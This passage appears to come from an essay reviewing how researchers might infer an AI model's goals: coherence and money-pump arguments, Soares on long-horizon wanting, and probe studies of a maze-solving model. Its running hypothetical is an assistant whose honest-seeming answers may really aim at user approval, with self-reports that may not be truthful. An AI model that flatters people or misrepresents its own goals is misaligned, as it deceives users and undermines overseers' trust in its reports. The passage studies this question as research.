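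Another approach is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that she loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. If she wants money, she is relying on the odds, which favour her. If she is attracted to Bob and wants him to win, she is relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has the pair. Her call is rational under either goal, even though the two goals are exact opposites.

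An observer could tell which explanation is right by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Reading her decision procedure would also work if it showed whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but the observer would need to know what the parts of the procedure represent. A language model's internal numbers have no labels, so a researcher must infer what they represent and could be wrong.

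Self-reports can't supply the missing assumption on their own. When the assistant says "I want accurate reports", that sentence is part of its behaviour, so the reversed interpretation predicts it too. To use it as evidence, the researcher must assume that the assistant is both trying and able to describe itself truthfully. Armstrong and Mindermann also reject simply asking people how rational they are, because people's judgements about their own values change with details as trivial as question order.

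Atkinson and colleagues' experiments, which trained preferences into a model, give some reason to trust such reports. But they assumed that the model's trained choices showed what it preferred, so they had already ruled out the reversed interpretation.

It seems reasonable to assume that an assistant doesn't systematically defeat its own goals. This assumption rules out the reversed goals, but the goal could still be either honesty or approval, because an assistant could pursue either competently. According to Arghal and colleagues, experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer can design the environments and the agent perfectly maximises a utility function, sees its whole environment and generalises perfectly. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

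### Does consistency imply a goal?

Some AI safety researchers have argued that advanced AI systems will have goals because inconsistency puts an agent at a disadvantage. According to their coherence arguments, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be led to give up things it values for nothing. They therefore expect capable systems to become consistent, and consistent systems to pursue their goals.

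Rohin Shah objected that maximising expected utility is compatible with any behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his point with a creature that just twitches on the ground. It maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does at each point in history and 0 to anything else. R_π is constructed in the same way. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't necessarily wasted their money, because they may have wanted the trip. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument but argues that he misses an important connection between consistency and goals.

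Consistency tests on language models avoid Shah's objection by limiting what the utility function can depend on. If a model's choices form a cycle, no function of the options alone can fit them, though one that also depends on which pair is offered still can. A good fit across hundreds of outcomes is therefore a real finding, because the choices might not have fit. It shows that the choices follow an order, but not that the model tries to bring about the outcomes ranked highest.

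Grace replies to Shah that consistency can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. She adds that behaviour may look consistent while coming from conflicting preferences. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, pays $7 for an upgrade that adds morning classes, and then gets $1 off by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. An observer could say that the program just likes accepting offers. But if it wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently each time, it has a reason to change.

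She expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed, because a system that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it wastes effort. An agent whose valuation of a red ball varies between 10 and 15 blue ones would probably settle on a figure like 12. It is much less likely to start valuing its own past sequence of trades.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people still violate expected utility in Allais's case. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent that reforms itself would need to notice the inconsistency, face a large enough loss, respond by wanting to be consistent, and be able to change its preferences. A chatbot can't retrain itself during a conversation, so any pressure on it would come mostly from its developers.

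The reply to Shah is convincing as a claim about tendencies, but it doesn't help much with identifying a goal. It applies only to systems that already have something like preferences, and whether the model has them is part of what the researcher is trying to find out. An assistant that became more consistent could also become more consistently honest or eager for approval.

### A money pump and how to avoid it

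In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) challenges an earlier step in the coherence arguments. He argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

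The remaining arguments are money-pump arguments. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes them as arguments that an otherwise rational agent would end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Ruth Chang suggested one in 1997 that targets incomplete preferences instead of cyclic ones, and Thornley discusses it.

Suppose the assistant can hold a report until someone checks it (A), hold it with the check an hour later than necessary (A−), or deliver it at once with a note (B). It prefers A to A−. It doesn't rank B against either of them, because it has no settled way of trading punctuality against accuracy. The pump then works as follows:

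1. The report is on hold, which is A. The user offers to switch to B. The assistant doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
2. The user then offers to switch from B to A−. The assistant doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may accept again.
3. The assistant ends up with A−, although it could have kept A, which it prefers.

The assistant's preferences don't force it to accept both offers. Thornley proposes that the assistant never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it therefore refuses A− and keeps B. This is consistent with its preferences, because it doesn't rank A− above B.

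The policy could cause trouble only if it sometimes required the assistant to choose an option it liked less. Suppose the assistant has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If it prefers A to B, the policy rules out B and leaves C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to C, and since it knew what choices were coming, it would have kept A.

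This proof assumes that the assistant can predict its own later choices and that its strict preferences are transitive. The policy also requires it to remember what it has turned down. A language model that gets the two offers in separate conversations could still end up with A− unless someone includes the earlier choice in its prompt.

The policy can also mislead a researcher, because an assistant that refuses A− and keeps B appears to prefer B. To check, the researcher could offer the same two options in a fresh conversation where A never came up. An assistant that prefers B would still choose it, while one that doesn't rank the two might pick either.

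Thornley's argument makes it plausible that a capable agent could leave some options unranked, so money pumps don't justify treating every forced choice as a preference. Gustafsson's arguments for the other von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms depend on completeness, so they don't apply to such an agent either. Wentworth and Lorell give a separate reason to expect complete preferences, based on what subagents gain by agreeing in advance rather than on exploitation.

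### Wanting as part of doing long tasks

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, connects goals to performance instead of consistency. He says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. Long projects in an unpredictable world keep hitting obstacles, and a system that picked a new target after each one would rarely finish. Soares therefore expects success at long tasks and this kind of wanting to develop together.

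Soares doesn't think the system has to want what its developers trained it for. Early humans behaved as if they wanted to pass on as many of their genes as possible. The invention of birth control showed that they had wanted other things, which used to have the same result. It separated those goals, just as the question about the total separates honesty from approval. If Soares is right, an assistant that finishes a week-long project has some persistent target, but we can't tell which one from its success.

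The target may also come from the instructions. A chess program can win from almost any position, but it does nothing if someone knocks over the board. An assistant could likewise persistently pursue whatever its prompt asks for without having any goal that lasts beyond the task. To test this, a researcher could reverse the instructions halfway through a project and see whether the assistant still works towards the original result.

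### Best interpretation or inner structure

Whether there is one right answer about the assistant's goal depends partly on what it means to have a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds a version of interpretationism, the view that goals should be attributed according to how well they predict and explain behaviour. On that view, if honesty and approval predict the assistant's behaviour equally well, there may be no further fact about which one is its goal.

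In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis lets the interpreter use physical facts as well as behaviour, and adds principles that an interpretation should satisfy. One is that people mostly act reasonably given their beliefs and desires. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for, and it counts against the reversed interpretation.

On the alternative view, an agent has a goal only if it contains a structure that encodes the goal and helps produce its behaviour. There can then be a fact about whether the assistant wants honesty or approval, even if nobody has found a situation where the two goals would lead to different behaviour. A researcher has to look inside the network to find out.

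Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either kind of evidence can measure goals objectively. They think behavioural measures describe how well a system fits the observer's model, and that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own setting. The measures also become impractical when agents respond to one another. For example, if one mouse sees a second mouse move away from cheese, it has to work out whether the second mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

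They argue against looking for goals in a model's inner structure, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. That classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

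The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Many different sets of weights can compute the same function, so it is hard to find out what separately trained networks do by comparing their raw weights. Researchers who study a language model's goals usually look at its activations while it works on a task, and they can compare many runs of the same network. Sorting points into two classes is also a very limited example of having a goal.

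### Looking for a goal inside a maze-solving model

Arghal and colleagues accept that behaviour alone isn't enough, so they combine it with evidence from inside the model. They tested GPT-OSS-20B on mazes of five sizes and six wall densities. The model could see the whole maze as text and moved one step at a time. The main tests used ten mazes for each combination of size and density, with ten runs per maze, for a total of 3,000 runs.

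The model chose optimal moves less often in larger and denser mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model's success didn't depend on accidental features of the layout. The researchers also added keys to some mazes to see whether the model would pursue something other than the goal square.

| Maze | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The model needs a key to open a door | It reached the goal in every run |
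| There is a key but no door | It nearly always reached the goal, but 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key |
| Two paths are equally short and one contains a useless key | It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% without a key |

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The best type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and its estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were off by less than two steps on average. On these reconstructed maps, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available. On average, 57.9% of its mistakes in the real maze were correct moves on the reconstructed map. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the maze rather than a lack of direction towards the goal.

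The evidence for that interpretation is limited. The real maze predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed maps did, at about 87% on average. The maps did better only when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, which also makes it easier for a move to count as correct. An inaccurate map will also make some mistakes look right by chance. Comparing the results with maps with random errors of the same size would show how much of the 57.9% is due to chance.

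The activations also contained information about upcoming moves. A probe correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward. Before reasoning, the probe got all five of the next moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because paths often continue in a straight line. The reconstructed maps became less accurate after reasoning, which suggests that the activations shifted from representing the maze's layout to representing the next step.

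Evidence that these structures cause the model's behaviour is weak. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a maze where the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. This evidence is much less direct than that of Gilg and colleagues, who changed Gemma's choices by steering along a single direction.

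Even a perfect map wouldn't show that the model wants to reach the goal square, because a model that wanted to avoid the square would also need to know where it was. The map is closer to a belief than to a desire. The prompt also told the model where to go, so the study shows how it handles a goal it has been given, not whether it has one of its own.

For the assistant that always answers honestly, a researcher would need to find out which internal information determines the answer. They could look for one representation of what the user hopes to hear and another of whether the total is right, then change each separately. If only the first change affects the answer, the assistant is probably seeking approval. If only the second does, honesty is the better explanation. If neither does, the assistant may be repeating an answer that training rewarded, or the researcher may have changed the wrong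 part of the network.
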